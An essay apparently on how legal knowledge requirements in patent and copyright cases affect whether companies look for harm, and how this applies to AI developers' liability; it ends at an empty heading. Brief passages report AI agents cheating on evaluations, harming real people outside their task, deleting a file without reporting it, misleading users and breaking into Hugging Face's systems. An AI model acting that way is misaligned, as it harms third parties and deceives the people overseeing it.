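In the late 1980s the French company SEB invented a home deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. It obtained an American patent in 1991, and the fryer sold well. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), SEB's competitor Sunbeam in 1997 asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with similar fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its appearance. The fryer had no American patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market.

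Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha started selling the fryer to Sunbeam the same month.

SEB eventually sued Pentalpha. A jury found that Pentalpha had infringed the patent directly through its own sales, for which it was liable whether or not it knew of the patent, and had also induced Sunbeam to infringe. Pentalpha objected to the second finding because it had not known about the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued.

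The Supreme Court upheld the verdict eight to one. The evidence met both parts of its test for willful blindness, because a jury could find that Pentalpha thought SEB's fryer was very probably patented and deliberately avoided confirming it. Pentalpha had researched the market and thought SEB's technology was worth copying. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many American patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually had no American patent markings. The justices could think of no reason for misleading the lawyer except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". When asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better if he had known about the copying, Sham said only that patent searches were not easy.

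Pentalpha's half-hearted search hurt it in court. If it had copied the fryer and never called a lawyer, SEB would have lacked its best evidence that Pentalpha had deliberately avoided the truth. The choice of an unmarked fryer would still have looked suspicious, but perhaps not enough to prove willful blindness. So the willful blindness doctrine does more to deter sham searches than to get companies to search.

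Justice Kennedy, who dissented, thought the Court did not need the doctrine, because hiding the copying from the lawyer might itself show that Pentalpha knew. He also doubted that willful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, and suggested that the reason for not finding out may matter. That could make a difference for a company with a respectable reason not to look, such as protecting its customers' privacy, though it hardly helps Pentalpha.

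### Services that could not see their users' files

In 1984 the Supreme Court gave makers of copying equipment a strong defence. Universal and Disney had sued Sony because people were using its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a seller is not liable for its customers' infringement if the product is capable of substantial lawful uses. Many people recorded programmes just to watch them later, and the majority considered this lawful.

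Sony knew that some buyers would infringe, but it could not tell which ones and had no control over its recorders after selling them. Judge Richard Posner (2003), in *In re: Aimster Copyright Litigation*, pointed out that Sony could have left out the fast-forward button to make it harder to skip advertisements, which he regarded as infringement. The majority in 1984 did not discuss such design changes. Its leniency turned out well for the film studios too, because people came to use video recorders mainly to watch films they had bought or rented.

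A company that runs an online service stays in contact with its users, unlike a company that makes video recorders. Napster, an early music-sharing service, kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers, although the songs passed directly between users. In 2001 an appeals court held that Napster could be liable if it knew about specific infringing files and failed to stop them spreading. Napster shut down because it could not comply with the resulting court order. Its successors built services that gave them less information or less control.

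| Service | What the operator could see or control | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Napster | Had a central index of file names and could bar users | Probably liable |
| Aimster | Matched users' searches on its server, but encryption hid what they sent each other | Probably liable; the encryption did not excuse it |
| Grokster and Morpheus | Had no central index and no control once users had the software | Not liable, according to an appeals court; the Supreme Court reversed because of evidence that they had encouraged infringement |

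John Deep, who owned Aimster, argued that he could not know which songs people were copying because the software encrypted everything they sent. Posner rejected this, calling Aimster's approach an "ostrich-like refusal" to find out how much infringement was going on. He accepted that encryption protects privacy and is not wrong in itself, but held that a service that would otherwise be liable could not use it to escape liability.

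Other evidence also counted against Aimster. Its tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples, and for $4.95 a month members could download the 40 most popular songs with a single click. Aimster offered no evidence that anyone had used the service lawfully. The case therefore doesn't show how a court would treat an encrypted service with many lawful users.

Encryption also has legitimate engineering advantages. The computer scientist Ed Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Aimster Loses* that decrypting and re-encrypting files at a central server takes extra processing and could let an intruder steal them. Aimster apparently never made this argument.

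Posner separated privacy from willful blindness with a test close to negligence, which asks what it would cost the operator to see more of what its users do. If users infringed on a large scale, the operator would have to show that substantially reducing the infringement would be disproportionately expensive. An operator that could stop most of the copying for $50,000 a year would have trouble defending its design, but one that could do so only by reading the confidential messages of a million office workers might succeed.

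The law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that Grokster and StreamCast, the company behind Morpheus, tried to avoid Napster's fate by doing without a central index. Grokster's software kept its index on some of the users' own computers, and Morpheus passed each search from one computer to the next. The design worked at first. The Congressional Research Service describes their case as the first music piracy case in which a court protected file-sharing software companies from liability.

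In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision because of evidence of the companies' intent. They had courted former Napster users, had not tried to develop filters, and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The Court added that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself to make them liable. A competitor with the same software but more careful marketing might therefore have won.

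These cases suggest that a knowledge requirement can affect how companies design a product, although each design may have had other advantages. A decentralised system, for example, may be cheaper to run. An AI developer can similarly choose to run a model on its own servers and keep logs, or to let customers run it on their own computers, where the developer sees much less of what they do.

### 163,148 notices and 32 disconnections

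The internet provider Cox had been told about piracy. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026) reports that MarkMonitor, which monitored piracy for Sony and other record companies, sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years.

Cox had a 13-strike policy, which began with polite requests and could end in disconnection. Over the two years it disconnected only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, or about one for every 5,100 notices. According to Ochoa, it disconnected hundreds of thousands in the same period for not paying their bills. Cox seems to have been reluctant to lose paying customers over piracy, though many of the notices may have concerned the same accounts, and a customer who does not pay is a more obvious problem for Cox than one who downloads music.

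An appeals court had ruled in a separate case that Cox did not qualify for the copyright safe harbour because it had not reasonably carried out a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. In the Sony case, a jury then found Cox liable for willful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded just under $100,000 for each, or $1 billion in total.

In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial on damages. It rejected the vicarious liability claim because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed, so Cox did not profit directly from the infringement. But it upheld the contributory infringement finding. The jury had seen evidence that Cox traced repeated infringements to particular accounts and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

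That rule gave providers a strong, perhaps too strong, reason to act on notices. Suppose a household brings in $400 a year and, after several notices, keeping it as a customer carries a 1% chance of a $100,000 award. The provider's expected liability of $1,000 would exceed the $400 in revenue, so it would disconnect the household, even if the only infringer was a teenager whose downloads cost the record companies $50 and the rest of the family needed the connection for work and school.

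### Thomas and Sotomayor on what Cox knew

On 25 March 2026 all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that contributory infringement requires intent. The Congressional Research Service explains that a copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or that its service is "tailored to that infringement". A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use. Internet access has many such uses, and Cox had not promoted piracy but had discouraged it by sending warnings and suspending or disconnecting accounts.

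Thomas drew on a 1911 case about an unlicensed silent film adaptation of the novel *Ben Hur*. The Court remarked in that case that a seller of alcohol does not become an accomplice merely by knowing that the buyer plans to use it unlawfully. The film's producer still lost, because it had advertised the film for the use that infringed.

Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. Sony could do nothing about a Betamax after selling it, whereas Cox could close an account after learning that someone was using it to infringe. He also points out that Thomas did not discuss the knowledge-based test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years. Other scholars are more favourable. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, call the decision "a welcome corrective".

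Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have left room for liability for aiding and abetting. Under that approach, a court can sometimes infer intent if a company acts knowing that wrongdoing is substantially certain to result. Sotomayor thought Cox knew too little for that. After three notices about a family home, Cox might know that someone would almost certainly use the connection to infringe again, but not whether that person was a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. It knew even less about connections at hospitals, student housing and military bases.

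Sotomayor's approach would still give companies some reason to act on precise knowledge, but also some reason to avoid getting it. If Cox offered parents a service that recorded which person in the house downloaded each file, it would lose part of the defence that Sotomayor accepted.

The justices also disagreed about the safe harbour. Sony argued that Congress must have expected internet providers to be liable in cases like this one, because it would otherwise have had no reason to offer them protection in return for disconnecting repeat infringers. Thomas replied that the safe harbour only creates defences. The statute also provides that a company's failure to qualify does not count against its other defences.

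Sotomayor objected that the ruling made the safe harbour obsolete. She argued that internet providers no longer faced a realistic prospect of secondary liability "regardless of what they know about their users' activity", so they had little reason to meet its conditions. Thomas's point about the statute does not answer this argument about incentives.

### What followed

On 6 April the Supreme Court set aside an appeals court's decision in a similar case, *UMG v. Grande*, and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Cox*. The appeals court had relied on the kind of knowledge-based test that the justices had just rejected.

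Ochoa predicts that websites which store users' files will keep removing infringing material when copyright owners complain. Such a site may be liable for direct or vicarious infringement, neither of which requires intent, and the safe harbour protects it from both. Internet providers like Cox have much less reason to keep disconnecting people. One could test this by comparing internet providers' disconnections and video sites' removals before and after March 2026. If Sotomayor and Ochoa are both right, only the disconnections should have fallen.

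Congress could change the rule. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers could define how much knowledge or intent contributory infringement requires, make some of the safe harbour's conditions compulsory, or investigate whether companies had stopped meeting them. Ochoa thinks Congress is unlikely to agree on a law that satisfies the main interest groups.

The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when users generate infringing content. Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, has cited the decision in asking a California court to narrow a copyright suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios reply that they can still sue over intentional promotion of infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They seem to be right, since inducement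 is one of the two grounds for liability that Thomas kept. They would still need evidence that Midjourney encouraged infringement, not just that it knew about it.

Copyright owners may find ways around *Cox*. Ochoa expects them to argue that a company's knowledge of specific infringements shows intent, and reports that one court has already distinguished the case on similar grounds, which he considers weak. He also expects more vicarious liability claims, particularly against services that earn money from advertising. In trademark law, a company is still liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants to challenge this rule, which is very close to the one the Court has now rejected for copyright.

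### Does an intent requirement remove the reason to stay ignorant?

It largely does, but it also removes the reason to act on knowledge. Suppose some users of an online service cause $20 million of harm a year. The company could identify them for $1 million. Closing their accounts would prevent the harm but cost $3 million in lost revenue. Assume that victims recover all their losses whenever the company is liable.

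| What the company does | Cost under strict liability | Cost if it is liable only for what it knew | Cost if it is liable only for what it intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | $20m | $0 | $0 |
| Looks and closes the accounts | $4m | $4m | $4m |
| Looks and does nothing | $21m | $21m | $1m |

Strict liability leads the company to look for the harmful users and close their accounts, while under either of the other rules it saves money by not looking.

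Now suppose the same usage data would also help the company improve its product, and the improvement is worth $2 million. Under the knowledge-based rule, the company still does not look, because it would then have to close the accounts and would end up $2 million worse off. Under the intent rule, it looks and gains $1 million, but it leaves the accounts open, so the victims are no better off.

If a victim sent the company a free list of the harmful users, it would close their accounts under the knowledge-based rule, because $3 million is much less than $20 million. Under the intent rule it could ignore the list. This is roughly how *Cox* changed the position of internet providers, which had been getting such lists from copyright owners for years. (*Cox* concerns copyright, and people whom an AI model injures may be able to sue for negligence, which requires neither knowledge nor intent.)

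The intent rule still gives a company some reason to act. Cox's warnings and disconnections helped show that it was not encouraging piracy, although it won with only 32 disconnections in two years. Managers also have reason to be careful about what they write, because an email welcoming pirates as customers would be far stronger evidence of intent than a spreadsheet listing them.

Websites that store users' files still benefit somewhat from ignorance, because they still need the safe harbour, whose protection depends on what they know.

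## Does evidence from patents and copyright apply to AI models?

The evidence applies better to model failures than to misuse, and better to hazards that people have already described than to new ones. Patents and copyrights have owners who know what they own and can look for anyone using it, but a hazard in an AI model has no owner and may stay unknown until a test or an accident reveals it.

### Looking it up or finding it out

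A manufacturer can search for patents in a public register. The search may be slow and the patents vague, but each patent already exists, with a written description of what it covers. With an AI model, someone has to think of a possible hazard before the developer can write a task that would reveal it, run the model on that task and judge the results.

The answers also change from one model to the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can mount new kinds of attack on a well-defended practice network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

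Many test results are rates, which leave room for argument about what the developer knew. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. In those tests, attempts to get help with biological weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. But they probably aren't independent, OpenAI might close the account after the third try, and the answer might be useless. A developer could read that figure and sincerely believe its model was safe enough. As with the phone maker's doubtful patent, the developer may be better off without such a result.

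Measured safety also depends on the test format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that it can differ by about 5–20 percentage points between formats, so a multiple-choice test may be a poor guide to how a model behaves as an agent in a customer's software. Tests can also give false alarms, unlike the $2 million test in the earlier example. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so a model that seems able to break into a network may instead have exploited a flaw in the test.

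Evaluating an AI model can hurt people, unlike reading a patent. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring it introduced before resuming most of its work. A strictly liable developer would have to count liability for such accidents as a cost of testing.

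These differences matter least for familiar hazards. Gray Swan has run its chemical and biological tests on 54 models each, so a developer can estimate what a similar test would cost, much as a drug company can estimate the cost of a patent search. Looking for an unfamiliar hazard is more like the phone maker's patent search, which electronics companies often skip. AI developers might also skip the search unless the possible damages were much larger.

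Skipping the search for hazards does more harm in AI than in patents or copyright, however, because others may not find a new hazard in time. The law professor Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that society relies heavily on the leading developers to discover such risks.

### Who would send the notices?

Copyright owners sent Cox more than 160,000 notices because piracy was costing them money. The dental clinics in the worm example had no reason to write to a developer they had never heard of, so somebody else would have had to look for the harm on their behalf.

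One solution is to pay people to look for harm. In spring 2025, AISI and Gray Swan held a month-long public contest to make AI agents misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per success. Another Gray Swan contest in November 2026 drew 4,508 people, about a quarter of whom broke at least one model. So prize money can replace a rights holder's interest as a reason to look, at least for the kinds of harm the organisers think to include.

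The information a developer gets this way may be quite general. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private to keep them out of training data, so a developer that reads only the public scores learns how often its safeguards fail, but not which requests got through. Karim's memo at YouTube was similarly general, since it named *South Park* but gave no web addresses. Outside testers also can't tell a developer which of its customers will write a worm.

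Independent researchers also test models without an invitation. They take some risk in doing so, because a researcher probing for dangerous advice can look like a criminal who wants it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies commit to protecting good-faith testers from legal action and from losing their accounts.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four evaluators the company has invited in: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about a hazard they described.

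OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over what the evaluators see and publish. It approves Transluce's staff, can request redactions and decides whether the staff get more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher complaining that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Viacom, by contrast, could search YouTube for its own programmes without asking for special access.

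An evaluator that needs a company's permission to assess it again has a reason to be lenient. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the disclosure standard that Transluce plans to use. Under that standard, evaluators disclose whether they currently work for the company they are assessing, but not whether they recently did or hope to. One person assessing Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the evaluators' form still recorded "No". This shows that the person had an incentive to be lenient, but not that the findings were biased. Copyright owners gain from removals and send many bad notices, whereas evaluators who depend on developers would be more likely to send too few.

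A government institute has less to gain from pleasing a developer, although it may need the company's cooperation to test a model before release. AISI's result on GPT-6.2 Astra gave OpenAI clear notice that the model could help attackers. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that AISI is not trying to impose requirements on developers. Its findings would therefore matter most where the law already held developers liable for ignoring what they knew.

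Users can report a model's failures because they often suffer from them. In a Gray Swan test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and did not report the deletion. In a real office, the other team would soon have complained. Users who misuse a model, however, will not report themselves.

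Some failures also escape the user's notice. METR's public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes five cases in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Routine monitoring could catch every incident on the list. But according to figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small firms do.

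### Whose model did it?

A patent owner may not know that a rival's golf ball uses its coating until it analyses the ball, but it then knows whom to sue because the maker's name is on the box. The dental clinics, by contrast, notice at once that their records are gone, but the worm may contain no clue about which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. A system like Content ID couldn't help them, because it needs a reference copy to match against, and nobody can supply one for a new worm.

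AI failures are usually easier to trace than patent or copyright infringement. If a hospital's AI assistant recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, the hospital knows which product it was using and may have a record of the conversation.

Under strict liability, a developer's decision to test depends on how often victims can trace the harm to it. In the example of the $2 million test, they always could. If they could trace it only 20% of the time, releasing the model untested would cost the developer $2 million on average, while testing would cost it $2.8 million. The developer would test only if victims could trace the harm more than 30% of the time. Strict liability might therefore lead a developer to test carefully for wrong drug doses but not for worms.

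### How large are the losses?

Research in Motion was able to raise even the huge sum it paid to settle a patent suit over the BlackBerry. Copyright awards, such as the jury's against Cox, can be far larger than the copyright owner's loss.

Mass injury produces the opposite error, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million. It would refuse to pay $100 million for a test certain to prevent the disaster, even though the test would prevent five times that much expected harm.

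Some producers in patent cases are also bankrupt, but they were bankrupt before anyone sued. A disaster could bankrupt even a rich AI developer. Patent awards are therefore a reasonable guide to how developers would respond to the risk of ordinary injuries, such as an overdose in one hospital, but a poor guide when the risk is a catastrophe.

### Who can still do something about it?

Cox carried its subscribers' data and could do little about piracy except send warnings or cut off a whole household. An AI developer shapes the model that does the harm, and can train it to refuse requests for malware without affecting customers who never ask for it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer that also runs the model on its own servers can monitor usage, limit or revoke access, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. Sympathy for an internet provider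 that knew about piracy but had no precise way to stop it is therefore a weak argument for leniency towards AI developers.

The deployer chooses the setting in which a model is used. For example, a hospital decides which records its assistant can read and whether a pharmacist checks the doses. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses companies that modify other companies' models. The original developer can't predict every modification, and the company making them may not know enough about the model to find the risks. A hospital that uses a model unmodified could have similar trouble. The developer knows the model and the hospital knows the patients, so neither may be able to do the whole search alone, unlike the supplier in the circuit board example.

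Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can then no longer see how people use the model or trace misuse to its source. They add that users can remove the safeguards and may ignore updates that fix flaws. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

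Once a developer releases a model's weights, it has roughly as little control over the copies as Sony had over a Betamax it had sold. The evidence about takedowns and closed accounts does not apply to downloaded copies, because the developer can't take them down. The evidence about searching before production matters more, because testing before release is the developer's last chance to keep a hazard out of circulation. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend more cautious thresholds for open-weight models. Open weights also help researchers and let users keep their data private, so releasing them is not evidence that a developer wanted to avoid knowing about its users, though in theory it could release them for that reason.

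Open weights make hazards easier for outsiders to find, since anyone with enough computing power can test the model without permission. Tests of closed models can also serve as a warning to open-weight developers. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An open-weight developer that reads about a dangerous ability in a closed model may have only a few months before its own model has it too.

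### Which findings carry over?

| Finding from patents or copyright | Misuse | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that must pay for past harm have a reason to search early | In part: tests can reveal what a model would help with, but victims often can't trace the harm | Well for ordinary injuries; in part for disasters that would bankrupt the developer |
| Companies search less when there is too much to check and the answers are vague | Well: known dangers have standard tests, but nobody can list the new ones | Well: customers use models in more settings than anyone can test |
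| Extra penalties for knowing discourage companies from looking into doubtful risks | Well: a low failure rate is as open to argument as a doubtful patent | In part: customers' complaints give the developer another reason to look |
| Victims search and send notices if companies don't | Not at all: future victims don't know who they are, so someone else has to look | In part: users notice many failures, but few small firms monitor for them |
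| Companies act on notices about specific items | In part: a developer can close an account but can't recall a downloaded model | In part: a developer can fix the model it runs, but not every downloaded copy |
| Companies block too much when mistakes are expensive | In part: a model may refuse honest programmers, who can switch to a competitor | In part: a model may refuse all medical questions to avoid a few wrong doses |
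| Companies look harder than the law requires if it is good for business | In part: only if misuse makes the news or drives customers away | Well: customers want a model that works |
| An internet provider can do little except disconnect people | Not at all: a developer can train its model to refuse | Not at all: a developer can correct its model before release |

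## What must be proved today against an AI developer or deployer?

As of December 2026, most people injured by an AI model can sue the company behind it without proving that the company knew of the danger. American victims usually have to prove that the company was careless or that its product was defective. In the European Union, a directive that applies from 9 December will require proof of a defect but not of carelessness, though it covers fewer kinds of loss. A company's knowledge matters mainly when a victim wants it to pay for someone else's wrong or sues under one of a few statutes that require intent.

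### Negligence in American courts

An American negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*). Suppose a hospital's AI assistant recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, and a nurse gives it to a patient. To win against the developer, the patient must show that a careful developer would have acted differently, for instance by running a standard test on drug doses, and that this would have prevented the overdose. Ignorance of the error is no defence if a careful developer would have found it. The patient could also sue the hospital for letting the assistant set doses without a pharmacist checking them.

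The dental clinics in the worm example could also lose because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and a court might put $4 million of wiped records in that category. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

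Ramakrishnan also proposes a "malfunction doctrine". If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. For example, if a model hacked someone's bank account, the victim would not need to find out how the developer had tested the model. Product liability law already has a similar doctrine, but Ramakrishnan is asking courts to extend it to negligence.

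### Which product claims are really strict?

American lawyers call product liability strict, but how strict it is depends on the kind of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable for such a defect no matter how careful it was. This category rarely fits an AI model, because every customer usually gets the same one. A victim could argue that a model departs from its intended design when it breaks its developer's rules, but it is hard to say what the intended design was, because nobody designs a language model's answers one by one.

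Most AI claims therefore concern the product's design, which states test in different ways. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This test is close to negligence, since the victim has to show what the company should have done instead. Other courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This consumer expectations test is strict in substance, because the maker's knowledge and care are irrelevant.

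Florida's Supreme Court favours the consumer expectations test. California uses that test when ordinary users can form reasonable expectations about a product. Otherwise the victim can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn. In California, it must warn of risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. A developer could therefore be liable for not warning of a hazard described in published research, even if nobody at the company had read it.

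### Is a chatbot a product?

These tests apply only if the court accepts that there is a product. The best-known ruling on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after long conversations with companion characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, and that users had a free speech right to receive what the chatbot wrote.

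In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead. American courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products, so Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from the app's design rather than from its conversations. Garcia complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

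Conway allowed Garcia to bring claims against Google under both kinds of liability. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the technology behind Character.AI and helped to build it into the app. A company that makes a defective component can be liable without knowing about the defect. Garcia also alleged that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongs, a claim that requires actual knowledge. Conway allowed this second claim partly because Garcia alleged that internal Google reports had described the dangers of an earlier model, LaMDA.

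*Garcia* carries less authority than its fame suggests. Conway had to assume that the allegations were true, and the parties settled before a jury or appeals court considered the case. Harrison Dupré reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. Anyone who now wins damages from the company may have to share what is left with its other creditors.

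The distinction between content and design also helps people sue social media companies. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Because the verdict was for negligence, it did not settle whether a platform is a product.

OpenAI faces many similar suits, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases against the company proceed together, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. In April a federal judge declined to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik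 Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The judge rejected the argument that the suit should be dismissed because the family had a parallel case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product.

### What if the user commits a crime?

After a gunman attacked Florida State University in April 2025, victims and relatives sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack or helped plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI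 Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One widow has answered that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

A user's crime does not automatically excuse the company. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the crime was foreseeable. A landlord who leaves the front door of a block of flats broken may have to compensate a tenant after a burglary, because the point of repairing the door is to keep burglars out. Similarly, a developer is careless if it doesn't test whether its model writes malware, because somebody may ask for it. The victims do not have to show that the developer knew about the particular user who committed the crime.

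Conway used similar reasoning in *Garcia*. Under Florida law, a company that creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it owes a duty to reduce that risk. This reasoning may help the Florida State plaintiffs, although one trial judge's ruling does not bind another. OpenAI's argument about factual information seems stronger than its argument about the gunman's plans. If ChatGPT gave him only facts he could have found elsewhere in a minute, answering may not have been careless and may have made no difference.

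Suing the developer as the criminal's accomplice is harder. Aiding and abetting normally requires both actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack just by offering terrorists the same services as everyone else. Conway found *Taamneh* different from her case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI. A developer that sells the same model to ten million people has done no such tailoring, so victims of misuse will usually do better to sue it for its own negligence.

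Even if the developer loses, it may not have to pay for all the harm. Suppose a jury finds the customer who wrote the worm 90% at fault and the developer 10%. Some states use joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect everything from any defendant at fault, so the clinics could get their full $4 million from the developer. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The clinics would get $400,000 from the developer and nothing from the customer, who disappeared. Some states compromise by making a defendant pay for everything only if its share of the fault is above a threshold, often 50% or 51%. The clinics would get $400,000 under that rule too, because the developer's share is below the threshold.

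Proportionate liability can therefore weaken the incentive to test. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to pay only a tenth of the harm would face an average cost of $1 million if it released its model untested. The test costs $2 million, so the developer would skip it.

States make exceptions. In a 1997 case about a shooting in a shop's car park, Florida's Supreme Court held that careless companies could not reduce their share of the liability by blaming the gunman. A 2023 statute changed this for suits against property owners, but the older rule may still help the Florida State plaintiffs.

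Jurors may also shift blame away from the companies. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, and 36% gave some of it to the AI system itself. After learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault, participants moved that blame to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of these responses, depending on the counting method. The four scenarios concerned unintentional harm, so the results may not apply to a mass shooting.

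### Suits by states and campaigners

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. Eight of them filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. They also object to its collection of children's data. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims.

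These suits concern what OpenAI said about its products as well as what the products did. How much OpenAI's knowledge matters depends on the state. Arizona, for example, allows civil penalties under its consumer fraud law only for wilful violations, but a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was of the kind the law prohibits. Under that definition, ignorance would do little to protect a developer that advertised a model as safe without testing it.

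Knowledge could matter more in a suit over OpenAI's agents, which accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation in July 2026. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order against further break-ins and is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. The California law mainly targets people who knowingly access a computer without permission. A court may therefore have to decide whether an agent's actions can show what the company knew, or whether the law requires that a person at OpenAI knew about the break-in.

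### The new European rules

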